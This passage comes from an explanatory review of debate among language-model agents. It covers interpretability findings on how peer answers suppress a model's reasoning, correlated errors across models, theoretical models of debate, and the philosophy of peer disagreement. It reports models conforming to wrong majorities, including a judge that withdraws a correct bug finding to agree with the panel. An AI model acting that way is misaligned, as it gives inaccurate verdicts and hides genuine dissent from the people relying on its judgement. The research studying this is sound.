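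To find where the drop occurs, they ran each question with and without the peers. They copied the model's internal state at one layer of the run without peers into the same layer of the run with them, and checked whether the right answer came back. Copying at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, because later layers could still take in the peers' messages. Recovery began at layer 14, and copying at layer 18 or later restored 97% of the lost probability. The peers' influence on the answer is therefore nearly complete by layer 18 of 32. Mistral-7B showed this pattern in the same layers.

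Peers' messages influence a model mainly through attention. When Batra and colleagues blocked attention to those messages, they removed all of the measured influence in Llama and Gemma, but only 80% in Qwen3.5-9B, most of whose layers carry information forward without attention.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also identified internal features that were active when the model answered alone and weaker when peers disagreed. When they reset the features that the peers had changed most, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 22 points, and nearly all of the effect came from features that had weakened. They conclude that pressure suppresses the model's normal reasoning instead of switching on a separate mechanism for agreeing. But the reset raised the probability of the correct answer by only 3.5 points. Most of the freed probability went to other wrong options, so resetting these features isn't enough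 to recover the model's answer.

This and the score of 0.03 in Ni and Zou's main test might suggest that little of the first answer survives in Llama. However, Llama still represented the original step when Ni and Zou hid its first answer, so peer pressure doesn't always erase it.

### Yielding without anyone to please

Public compliance requires an audience, but several results suggest that models often switch answers without one. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that Llama yielded on 64% of the questions when given only the sentence "The correct answer is X", with no peers or arguments. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) inserts a wrong answer between two readings of the same question and changes only who, if anyone, appears to give it. As the title indicates, most of the measured conformity remains when no one appears to give the answer.

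Training models to please people isn't the main cause of yielding either. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared models from four families before and after the training that turns them into assistants, which includes learning from human feedback. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the models yielded at least as often before this training as after it. An audience may still make models yield more, but Bito and colleagues point out that few earlier experiments on conformity in models varied social factors such as whether answers are public.

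How often a model yields also depends on how the prompt presents the wrong answer. Llama yielded on 76% of questions when the three peers' arguments appeared in a user's message, and on 98% when the same arguments appeared as the model's own earlier turns. When one of the three peers argued for the right answer instead, these rates fell to 5% and 25%. A dissenter who only stated the right answer produced most of this reduction. When Kumarappan and Mujoo copied the internal state from runs with a dissenter into runs without one, the average probability of the right answer rose from 18% to 60%. The dissenter therefore seems to limit the peers' influence in the same layers where that influence normally takes effect.

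The exact rates should be read with caution because they depend on how Kumarappan and Mujoo measured yielding. They counted a model as yielding on a question if its activations in layer 25 were closer to the typical pattern for the wrong option than to that for the right one. They used this measure instead of counting written answers. They also ended each prompt with "The correct answer is (", which forces an immediate choice. Without this ending, the difference in yielding between four wrong peers and four correct ones ranged from 11 to 60 points, depending on how many questions they used to calibrate the measure.

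### Reading a unanimous vote

Some agents in a unanimous group may still represent their earlier premise, so Ni and Zou tested whether counting hidden answers works better than counting stated ones. They ran live debates among three copies of each model and counted the candidate answer that the lens ranked highest as each agent's hidden vote. After one round, the most common hidden vote was right slightly less often than the most common stated answer in all four models (69–79% of questions, depending on the model, versus 71–81%).

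In later rounds, the hidden votes were more accurate than the stated answers in only one model, Qwen3.6-27B. The accuracy of its stated answers dropped from 78% to 30% in the second round, while that of its hidden votes stayed at 66% or above. Nearly all the agents that abandoned a correct answer switched to one that no peer had given, so conformity doesn't explain the drop. Ni and Zou could not find the cause.

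The live debates also leave open how common silent dissent is, because only Llama had enough agents that switched from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one on facts the models knew. Llama had 29 such agents, with a score of 0.20 for the original step, while the other three models had between two and six each.

Reading activations is therefore not yet a practical way to check whether a consensus is genuine. A simpler safeguard is to report the agents' first answers alongside the final vote. In the cyclist example, the vote was five to zero for 25 km/h, but only two of the five agents had reached that answer before they read the others' answers.

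## Why do debating models settle on shared errors?

Language models tend to make the same mistakes even before they see each other's answers, so a wrong answer often has the most support when a debate begins. After a round or two, most of the models that disagreed have switched to it. The group looks more certain, but its agreement mostly reflects the initial answers.

### Five voters who are right 70% of the time

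The case for asking several agents goes back to a theorem by the French mathematician Condorcet, published in 1785. Suppose five voters choose between two answers, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

A majority of nine such voters would be right 90% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as more join. The theorem predicts this improvement only if each voter is right more than half the time. If each were right 35% of the time, a majority of five would be right only 24% of the time.

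The theorem also requires independent errors, which secret ballots don't guarantee. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, voters who never influence each other can still err together because of common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows how this limits a jury. Adding jurors averages out individual misreadings of the evidence, but it can't correct for evidence that points the wrong way. If the evidence is misleading in 10% of trials, even an enormous jury will be right only about 90% of the time.

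Copies of a language model are in a similar position, except that they share training instead of evidence. Adding copies makes the vote more likely to match the answer the model gives most often. When that answer is wrong, the vote is therefore more likely to be wrong too.

The effective number of voters is a common measure of how much such a group loses. If r is the average correlation between the errors of n voters, the group counts as

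n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters. This is the number of independent voters whose share of correct votes would vary by chance as much as the real group's does. Without correlation, n voters count as n, and with perfect correlation they count as one. Five voters with r = 0.5 count as about 1.7. Adding more voters with the same correlation can never bring the total above 1/r, which is two in this case.

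Groups with the same effective number can still differ in how accurate their majority vote is. Suppose again that five voters are each right 70% of the time and that r = 0.5. If they all copy one member on a random half of the questions and vote independently on the rest, the majority is right 77% of the time. Suppose instead that everyone gets the easiest 54% of the questions right, and each voter independently has a 35% chance on each of the rest. The individual accuracy and the correlation are the same as before, but the majority is right only 65% of the time. This is worse than a single voter, because on the harder questions the majority is right less often than one voter is.

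### How alike are models' errors?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42.3%, against 12.7% for random picks.

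When only one of three debating agents is right, it matters how often the other two give the same wrong answer. If they chose their wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time, and the debate would usually start in a three-way tie. If they agree 60% of the time, the right agent is usually outnumbered two to one.

However, models could agree more often than random picking would predict simply because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Many people would independently average the cyclist's two speeds and answer 25 km/h. The 60% is also an agreement rate among wrong answers, so it can't be used as r in the formula.

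Using models from different companies reduces shared errors only slightly. After accounting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on errors only 2.2 points more often than other pairs on the MMLU questions. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, by about 5.5 points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy.

Kohli (2026) measured r directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs already had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 voters. At this correlation,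 a panel of any size would count as fewer than 2.6 voters.

The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member, at 71.8%. In a simulation with independent judges who had the same error patterns, the vote was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, they were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas nine independent judges would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

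The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456, which reduced the panel to 1.94 effective voters.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters, depending on the dataset, and concludes that models are much less independent than people. The comparison favors people because the correct label is whatever most of them chose, so most of them can rarely be wrong at once. On pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.67 voters, so ambiguous sentences don't explain the models' low score.

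*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with decision models, a different type of automated judge. It reports that their errors were also correlated, even when more capable versions did the judging. Shared training, an overly literal reading of the instructions and a reluctance to give top marks could all have contributed, but the data can't separate these causes.

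### How repeated answers outweigh the question

Correlated errors would hurt a plain vote even if the agents never communicated. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer a mathematical account of what happens once they do. In their model, an agent reads the question and its peers' responses, infers an underlying idea (a "latent concept") and answers according to that idea. The weight it gives to an idea is proportional to

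P(idea) × P(question | idea) × P(response 1 | idea) × … × P(response n | idea).

The question contributes one factor to this product, and each response contributes another. In the cyclist example, suppose an agent that has read only the question favours "divide the distance by the time" over "average the two speeds" by 3 to 1, and that someone averaging the speeds is four times as likely to answer 25 km/h as someone dividing the distance by the time. After one response of 25 km/h, the odds in favour of the right idea fall to 3 to 4. They fall to 3 to 16 after two such responses and 3 to 64 after three.

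Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows without limit, the agent's next answer comes to depend only on the idea behind them, not on the question or the other responses. They also prove that if all the agents are identical, the chance that another round changes the group's favoured idea falls to zero as the group grows. The more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy at the end of the debate.

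These results apply to very large groups, while most debates have between three and ten agents. The proof also assumes that agents count every response as separate evidence, although three copies of a language model that make the same mistake provide hardly more evidence than one. Real agents may make this error too, but the proof does not establish that they do.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that once an agent has settled on an idea, neither the question nor the discussion affects its answer. This rules out agents that reread the question and check a peer's calculation step by step. The theorems should therefore fit factual questions better than the logic puzzles on which Wu and colleagues found large gains.

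Estornell and Liu tested the prediction by giving models eleven earlier responses and varying how many of them supported a randomly chosen answer. The more responses supported the answer, the more likely the models were to repeat it. This fits the theory, but an agent that weighed the evidence sensibly would also favor answers with more support.

Converging on the majority answer isn't always harmful either. In their experiments, a single copy of GPT-3.5 got 53% of arithmetic problems right, while six copies got 88% right after an ordinary debate. A vote among the six copies without any discussion might have achieved much of this gain.

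### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of debate's benefit comes from voting alone. They compare each agent's belief to an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball. After reading the group's responses, it adds a ball of the matching colour for each one.

Suppose five identical agents each have an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. After they answer, each agent adds one matching ball to its urn for each of the five responses. On average, three responses are right, which gives each urn nine right balls out of 15, still 60%. If all five are right, the share rises to 11 out of 15, or 73%. If only one is right, it falls to seven out of 15, or 47%. Across all possible rounds, the average stays at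 60%.

Such a process is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its current value. The theorem requires the average belief among the responses an agent reads to equal the agent's own belief, which is true of identical agents that all read one another.

Debate can make a vote less accurate without making any agent less accurate on average. In the urn example, a vote on the five agents' first answers is right 68.3% of the time, but a vote after one round is right 67.5% of the time. This small loss occurs because all five agents have added the same balls, so their next answers are correlated and fewer errors cancel out in the vote.

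Choi and colleagues also prove that a large enough vote almost always picks the right answer if each agent is more likely to give that answer than any other. Their main guarantee applies only to large groups, requiring more than 400 agents when there are four options and the right one is ten percentage points more likely than the runner-up. When a wrong answer is the most likely one, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong, as it is for Dietrich and List's jurors when the evidence is misleading.

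In their experiments, five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy for debates in which every agent reads all the others' responses.

| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

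Voting beat debate for both models, but Qwen's gap depends on a single test of 100 arithmetic questions. On that test, the vote was right 99% of the time and the two-round debate 76%. Averaged over the other six benchmarks, Qwen's two-round debate scored 73.4% and its vote 73.2%. Llama's vote still led by about 2.5 points without the arithmetic test. It is safer to conclude that debate added nothing to voting than that it always lowered accuracy.

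The individual agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. Hao and colleagues' copies of GPT-4o were an exception, since discussion made them somewhat more accurate than reconsidering alone did.

An exception like this is possible because the urn model assumes that agents count answers without judging them. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that if agents give more weight to confident peers, and confident peers are more often right, belief in the right answer rises on average with each round. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves something similar for agents that critically assess the discussion, as long as their assessments favour the truth. Real models may not meet these conditions. Models in the Aarhus experiments were less likely to follow scripted peers that declared absolute certainty, and meaningless filler persuaded a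 small model almost as well as real reasoning did.

The proof also requires a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list, so the result doesn't rule out improvement there. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the theorem with a seemingly opposing account of debate, which assumes that a correct answer is present at the start. That assumption often fails when copies of a model share an error, because none of them has the correct answer.

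Agents may also follow the majority more closely than the urn model allows. Suppose each of Condorcet's five voters adopted the majority's answer. Each would be right 84% of the time instead of 70%, and a second vote would give the same result as the first. On tricky questions, where each voter started with a 35% chance of being right, that chance would fall to 24%. Unchanged average accuracy across a benchmark could therefore hide gains on the easier questions and losses on the harder ones.

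### Unanimous after one round

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, followed a panel that behaved much like this. Seven models from seven providers judged whether 600 computer programs were correct, and their verdicts were checked by running each program on a full set of tests. The judges first voted without seeing each other's verdicts. They then voted in three more rounds, each time after seeing the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of each judge's reasoning. The table covers the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

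| Round | Unanimous panels | Majority correct | Verdicts changed since the last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First vote | 39.5% | 91.8% | – |
| 1 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 92.4% | 0.1% |

The majority was wrong about 24 programs in the first vote and 22 in the last. At least one judge dissented on 16 of the original 24 errors, but by the third round all 22 errors were unanimous. Over 90% of the increase in unanimity came in the first round.

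Dissent wasn't much of a warning of error in these 291 cases, although Shu argues that debate erased a warning because two thirds of the early errors came with visible dissent. The first vote was split on 176 programs, and the majority was wrong on about 9% of them, compared with about 7% of the 115 programs on which the judges were unanimous. After three rounds, the panel was unanimous on 289 programs and wrong on about 8% of those. A unanimous verdict was therefore about as reliable after the debate as before, and unanimous errors increased mainly because nearly every verdict had become unanimous.

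Among the 600 programs, when the first vote split four to three, the majority was right only 65.3% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the rest. Those splits would have been a good place to start checking verdicts.

### How much of the agreement came from peers?

To find out what produced the agreement, Shu repeated the first round under three other conditions, always starting from the same first verdicts. In one, the judges saw their peers' real verdicts without any reasoning. In another, they saw random verdicts with stock justifications. In the last, they saw nothing from their peers and were asked to take a second careful look. For the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition, these were the results:

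| What the judges saw | Unanimous panels |
| --- | --- |
| First vote, before any second look | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts | 78.2% |
| No peers | 83.6% |
| Real verdicts without reasoning | 89.6% |
| Real verdicts with reasoning | 93.9% |

When the judges took a second look without peers, their agreement rose about 80% as much as it did in full debate. Seven models from different providers moved toward the same verdicts without communicating, as one would expect if common causes shape their judgement. The request for a second look may also have contributed, for example by making every judge more lenient, which would raise agreement even if their judgement did not improve.

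Real verdicts alone produced 92% of the full increase in unanimity. Adding the reasoning raised unanimity by another 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Some of this second increase may be due to the longer prompt, since no condition included irrelevant text of the same length. The short excerpts and a limit on response length may also have kept the judges from making their best arguments.

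In the real debate, 96.3% of changed verdicts moved toward the majority that the judge had seen, but the control without peers makes this weaker evidence of conformity than it seems. Judges in the control couldn't see the majority, yet they changed about as many verdicts and unanimity still rose by 40 points, so most of their changes must also have gone toward the majority.

The random verdicts are better evidence that peers influence a judge. In that condition, 89.5% of changes were toward the displayed majority, although it carried no information about the program. This figure is a little inflated because 82% of the random verdicts were "correct" and most of the programs were too, so a judge that changed its verdict for good reasons would often have appeared to follow the majority. Judges were unanimous less often with random verdicts than without peers, which suggests that the random verdicts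 moved some judges away from a verdict they would otherwise have shared.

In the real debate, the judges split on seven programs in the first vote but later agreed unanimously on the wrong verdict. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection and wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation." The judge didn't address the bug in this explanation, although a model's explanation is weak evidence of why it switched.

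### The cases that dropped out

More than half of the 600 programs are missing from these results. Shu dropped a program as soon as one judge gave no readable verdict, which removed 277 programs in the first round and a total of 309 by the third. The dropped programs were much harder for the panel. Among those lost in the first round, 31.1% started with a four-to-three split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The panel's first vote was correct on 70.8% of the lost programs and 92.0% of the others.

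Shu dealt with part of this problem by following the same programs throughout. Comparing all 600 first votes with the votes on the programs that remained after one round would have overstated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points. But this method can't show how debate affects the missing programs.

One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses in the first round. Unanimity among the other six judges still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, so this judge didn't create the pattern. But this check covers only 298 programs, seven more than the original analysis, so it adds little about the contested cases.

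A smaller test on 141 maths problems gave a similar result. One round of debate raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2%, and unanimous errors rose from one to seven. The tests show that debate quickly removes disagreement on fairly easy questions. They don't show how debate affects the questions that divide a panel most, where the first majority is least reliable and a good argument could help most.

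### Three debaters and one effective voter

In MAD Bench, Batra and colleagues looked at questions on which the agents disagreed at first. They found that all three agents ended up with the same wrong answer more often after three rounds of debate than after revising alone. The share of such questions rose by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.6 for Gemma-4-E4B and 7.4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

In a longer test with 600 questions and twelve rounds, the agents almost stopped changing their answers. On questions where the agents disagreed at first, 94–99% of the debating groups were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% of the groups whose members worked alone. Three debaters counted as 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, and three agents working alone counted as 1.70 to 2.10. Under the formula, these counts correspond to error correlations above 0.9 with debate and between about 0.2 and 0.4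 without it.

Among groups that started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous within three rounds, 73–83% settled on the initial majority's answer. The lone dissenter's answer rarely became the group's. These results come from three small models, and the number of questions with readable answers varied from round to round.

A group with an effective number close to one can still be more accurate than a single agent. Once three agents always agree, they are right or wrong together, so the formula gives one. But if they have all adopted the answer of their first majority, each is now as accurate as that majority was. Counting their votes again adds nothing, and someone who sees only the final answers can't tell whether three agents found the same answer separately or two of them persuaded the third.

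## When should an agent yield to peers who disagree?

When several equally reliable peers independently agree on a different answer, they are usually right, so an agent that yields to them may be reasoning well even if its original answer was correct. Philosophers have argued since the mid-2000s about how far a person should yield in such disagreements.

Philosophers who study disagreement focus on epistemic peers, people who are about equally well informed and reliable on a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) points out that two people can be equally likely to answer a question correctly without being equally likely to be right if they disagree. You might think Taylor judges climate questions as well as you do, yet be 95% sure that Taylor would be the one in error if Taylor denied global warming. In past disagreements over maths problems between Danny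 and his classmate Janice, each was right 40% of the time and both were wrong the other 20%, so Danny should expect the same next time. Debating agents only have to decide whether to yield when they disagree, so their accuracy in disagreements matters more than their overall accuracy.

### Giving peers equal weight

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends who study the same crime statistics and reach opposite conclusions about whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s. Elga argues that if you regard your friend as a peer, you should think you are no more likely to be right than your friend is. This equal weight view is the best-known form of conciliationism, which holds that a peer's disagreement should move your confidence toward the peer's. Kelly (2011), who rejects the equal weight view, illustrates it in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order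 Evidence* with an agnostic who is 50% confident that God exists and an atheist who is 10% confident. On the equal weight view, both should move to 30%. The philosopher Richard Feldman similarly holds that two evenly matched people who reach opposite conclusions should suspend judgement.

Elga's main argument is that favouring yourself in disagreements would lead to an absurd conclusion. Suppose that whenever you and your friend disagreed, you were entitled to be 70% confident that the friend had made the mistake. After many disagreements, you could conclude that you were a much better judge than your friend without having checked a single answer.

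The equal weight view rests on a principle called Independence, which Christensen formulated in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. Under this principle, when you decide how far to trust someone who disagrees with you, you should set aside the reasoning that led you to your own answer. *From Independence to Conciliationism*, a critique, explains that the principle is meant to stop people from dismissing a dissenter just by assuming that their own answer is right and the dissenter's must therefore be wrong. In the cyclist example, agent 1 could discount agent 3's answer because agent 3 had done badly on earlier problems, but not on the grounds that the average speed is 24 km/h and not 25.

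It is harder to say exactly what an agent must set aside. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, notes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one particular run of reasoning or any reasoning of that type. An agent that repeats its calculation may count the result as new support on the narrower reading but not on the wider one. The wider reading would therefore make a debate prompt's request to re-examine one's solution much less useful. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to Christensen's wording and proposes a replacement.

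Elga acknowledges two awkward consequences of giving peers' opinions equal weight. People with clever friends would have to suspend judgement on almost every controversial question. Someone with 99 peers would have to give their own careful thinking only one hundredth of the total weight, so they might as well poll the group instead of thinking the question through.

Absurd answers cause another difficulty. Suppose you calculate that each person's share of a restaurant bill is $43, and a friend who is normally as good at arithmetic as you are says $450, which is more than the whole bill. Elga and Christensen agree that you may dismiss the friend's answer, and each offers an explanation of why this case is special. Kelly thinks the simplest explanation is that the evidence against $450 is overwhelming.

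### Counting the original evidence too

Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have compared opinions. Suppose the evidence makes a claim unlikely. One person reads the evidence correctly and is 20% confident in the claim, while the other misreads it and is 80% confident. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, although only one of them made a mistake.

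The problem is worse when both peers are mistaken. Suppose the evidence supports a confidence of 30%, but one peer is at 70% and the other at 90%. If they compare estimates and settle on 80%, the equal weight view counts their shared error as reasonable just because they compared estimates, although the evidence still supports 30%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes responding reasonably to new information from ending up with a reasonable belief. One could use this distinction to defend equal weight, since splitting the difference might be the right response to a disagreement even if it can't repair a belief that was unreasonable to begin with. Kelly replies that once the people at 20% and 80% split the difference, they have the same evidence and the same confidence, so it would be odd if 50% were reasonable for one of them and not for the other.

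Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, on which a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and what peers think of it. A peer's opinion is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about whether your reasoning was sound. Learning that you are drunk is also higher-order evidence, because it gives you a reason to doubt your reasoning even if you reasoned perfectly.

The weight of each kind of evidence varies from case to case. A valid proof can outweigh one colleague's doubts. As more peers give their opinions, those opinions make up more of the total evidence and can eventually outweigh almost any argument. Kelly adds that this holds only if the peers reached their views independently, because "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

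This view also avoids Elga's absurd result, because it doesn't entitle anyone to a fixed 70% advantage. You may conclude that you are the better judge only if your reasoning in the disputed cases really was better.

Bad reasoning can feel just like good reasoning. Kelly accepts this but replies that feeling the same doesn't make them equally justified. That seems right as an account of justification, but it doesn't give an agent a rule it can follow during a debate.

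### Two ways of standing firm

The right-reasons view says that a person who has judged the evidence correctly should keep their belief whatever their peers think, and that the peers should change their minds. Agolli (2026) sets out the philosopher Michael Titelbaum's argument for this view in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*. Titelbaum holds that it is never rational to be mistaken about what rationality requires. If your reasoning was sound but a misleading warning has convinced you that it wasn't, he would say you have made that kind of mistake, and you should give up the doubt and keep the conclusion.

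Kelly replies with a story about a mathematician who correctly proves a famous conjecture. Colleagues examine the proof separately, one after another, and each declares it unsound. Once the whole profession has rejected the proof, the mathematician can't reasonably remain practically certain of it. Kelly argues that even the first rejection should have lowered the mathematician's confidence somewhat. If the mathematician could ignore it completely, they would be just as confident when they met the second colleague and could ignore that rejection too, and so on through the profession. Kelly had once doubted that a peer's opinion adds anything for someone who already has the peer's evidence, partly because it seems to count the same evidence twice, but later changed position.

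Other philosophers, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, hold that the mathematician's belief can stay justified even when the mathematician has good reason to doubt the reasoning behind it. This view, called level-splitting, is appealing because a misleading warning about a proof doesn't change the proof. The standard objection is that it lets people dismiss any warning. Someone who believes a claim and also believes that their evidence doesn't support it can conclude that the evidence must be misleading in this case.

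Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that a person who keeps a belief despite a credible warning has a bad habit, even when the belief is justified. Credible warnings are usually right, so someone who always ignores them will keep many more false beliefs than true ones. It would be better to heed only the accurate warnings, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people can't normally do this, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice.

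This argument is about policies for when to yield rather than single beliefs, which makes it more useful for models that debate. A policy applies to thousands of questions, so researchers can count how many correct answers it saves and loses.

### How much should three dissenters count?

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, equally likely to be right, and an agent and its peers each answer 80% of such questions correctly. If the agent answers A, the odds that A is right are 4 to 1. A peer answers B 80% of the time when B is right and 20% of the time when A is right, so one peer's answer of B divides those odds by four. The odds become 1 to 1, a 50% chance that A is right, which is the same result as under the equal weight view.

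Three independent dissenters divide the odds by four three times:

4 × (1/4)³ = 1/16.

The chance that A is right is now 1 in 17, or about 6%. But if the three peers have copied one another, their agreement is only one piece of evidence, and the chance is still 50%.

Suppose instead that the agent can check its answer in a way that makes it right 99% of the time. Its odds of being right then start at 99 to 1, and three independent dissenters reduce them to 99 to 64, or a 61% chance. It should keep its answer, but with far less confidence. This calculation is consistent with the assumption of independence as long as the 99% comes from the check's record on other questions, not from the agent's conviction that it is right about this one.

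| Peers who answer B | Agent's reliability | Chance that A is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 80% | 50% |
| Three, independent | 80% | 6% |
| Three, always copying one another | 80% | 50% |
| Three, copying one another half the time | 80% | 39% |
| Three, independent | 99% | 61% |

For the peers who copy one another half the time, the chance that all three answer B is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.656 if B is right, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104 if A is right. Their agreement divides the odds that A is right by about 6.3, compared with 64 for independent peers.

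Giving up some correct answers is therefore rational. Over 1,000 questions, three independent peers would all oppose the agent with 80% accuracy about 109 times. The agent would be wrong in about 102 of these cases and right in about 6 (the figures are rounded). If it always yielded in these cases, it would gain 102 correct answers and lose 6. Most experiments with scripted wrong majorities consist entirely of cases where the agent is right and its peers are wrong, so a high rate of yielding in them doesn't by itself establish that a model reasons badly.

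An agent should aim for principled steadfastness, which means keeping its answer because good evidence supports it, but yielding when the evidence favours its peers. In the example, such an agent would hold out against three independent dissenters after the reliable check, but yield to them without it.

### When does another agreeing opinion add nothing?

Whether an agent should yield depends heavily on whether its peers are independent. Copying is the simplest way for peers to be dependent, but there are others. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, proposes a general test. A second opinion adds nothing to the first if you could have predicted it with certainty from the first opinion and from knowing how the two people work.

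In one of Barnett's examples, an expert judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of others judge it by their strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. The expert says a particular chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should be about 50% confident in each answer, because once one person has used the strut method, the others who use it are certain to agree. None of them copied anyone, so people's opinions can be dependent even when they don't influence each other.

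Even someone who copies can add information if they would have caught some mistakes. Suppose Chad copies Beth's exam answers but finds and corrects half of her errors. If Beth is right 80% of the time, an answer they agree on is right about 89% of the time. By contrast, Dawn asks three reliable friends and adopts the most popular answer. She may be more accurate than any of them, but someone who already knows their answers learns nothing from hers. Likewise, an agent that follows the majority in a debate adds no information for anyone who has already seen the other agents' answers.

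In debates, agents usually see arguments as well as answers. Barnett discusses a case in which Beth thinks of an argument that convinces Chad. Chad's agreement supports Beth's conclusion only to the extent that a bad argument would have been less likely to convince him. In Hao and colleagues' debates, agents with three allies yielded more readily to a correct opponent than to a wrong one, so their yielding was evidence for the opponent's answer. Agents with no allies did not, so their yielding gave almost no evidence about who was right.

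Opinions can also be partly dependent. Barnett considers students whose teacher explains some topics well and others confusingly, so that they tend to get the same problems wrong. Shared difficulty can make yielding the wrong choice. The voters in the earlier example are right 70% of the time overall but only 35% of the time on the hard questions, the only ones on which they disagree. On a two-option question, an agent that disagrees with three such peers is right 78% of the time. If they were all right 70% of the time on every question and made independent errors, the lone dissenter would be right only 16% of the time.

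Dependence can also make agreement stronger evidence. Suppose two people are each right five times out of six. Their agreement makes an answer about 96% likely if they are independent and 83% likely if one copies the other. Barnett shows that it can make the answer more than 96% likely if they have complementary skills and rarely make mistakes in the same area. This is a reason to combine models that fail on different questions, although models from different companies tend to share errors.

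### A single formula for both camps

Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that philosophers should stop looking for one rule about disagreement and use Bayes's theorem instead. If c is your confidence in a claim before you hear from your peers, your confidence afterwards should be

c × P(reports | true) / [c × P(reports | true) + (1 − c) × P(reports | false)].

The two probabilities are the chances of your peers giving the reports they did if the claim is true and if it is false. With several peers, each report's probability is calculated given the earlier reports, so a peer who merely repeats another doesn't change the result. The figures in the two-option example come from this formula.

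Real peers rarely come with exact probabilities, so Mulligan also recommends a simpler approximation. You start with your own confidence and, for each peer, add

weight × (the peer's confidence − the confidence you expected the peer to report).

The weight reflects how much independent insight the peer has. Mulligan gives the example of three equally successful professional gamblers who are each 80% confident that the same horse will win. The first two judge horses by their appearance on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system. The first gambler expected the second to be 80% confident, so learning the second's opinion changes nothing. But the first expected the third to be only 40% confident and gives that opinion a weight of 0.3, so the first gambler's confidence rises by 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4), to 92%. The third gambler's agreement is evidence because it comes from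 an independent method. Averaging the three opinions would leave the first gambler at 80%.

The formula supports yielding in some cases and standing firm in others. If one friend calculates that each share of a bill is $43 and another calculates $45, a weight of 0.5 gives the equal weight view. If a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4, Mulligan sets the weight near zero, so you keep your belief.

However, Mulligan chooses these weights to match the verdict that seems right, so the formula doesn't resolve the philosophers' dispute. Followers of Christensen would insist that you set the weight without relying on the reasoning your peer disputes, while Kelly would allow the quality of your reasoning to matter. The formula does show exactly where they disagree, and it accounts for dependence between peers, which the simplest equal weight view leaves out. There is little disagreement about dependence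 itself, since Elga and Kelly both say that agreement counts for less when peers are not independent.

### Are debating models a good test case?

Debates between models fit the philosophers' assumptions better than most human disagreements do. Experimenters can compare models' track records on thousands of questions with known answers. Copies of one model also have almost the same evidence, since they have the same training and read the same question. Experimenters can partly control how independent the agents are by keeping them apart, scripting the peers' answers or making one agent copy another, and they can measure how correlated the agents' errors are. They can also ask the same agent to reconsider without its peers, which nobody can do with a juror who has already heard the others.

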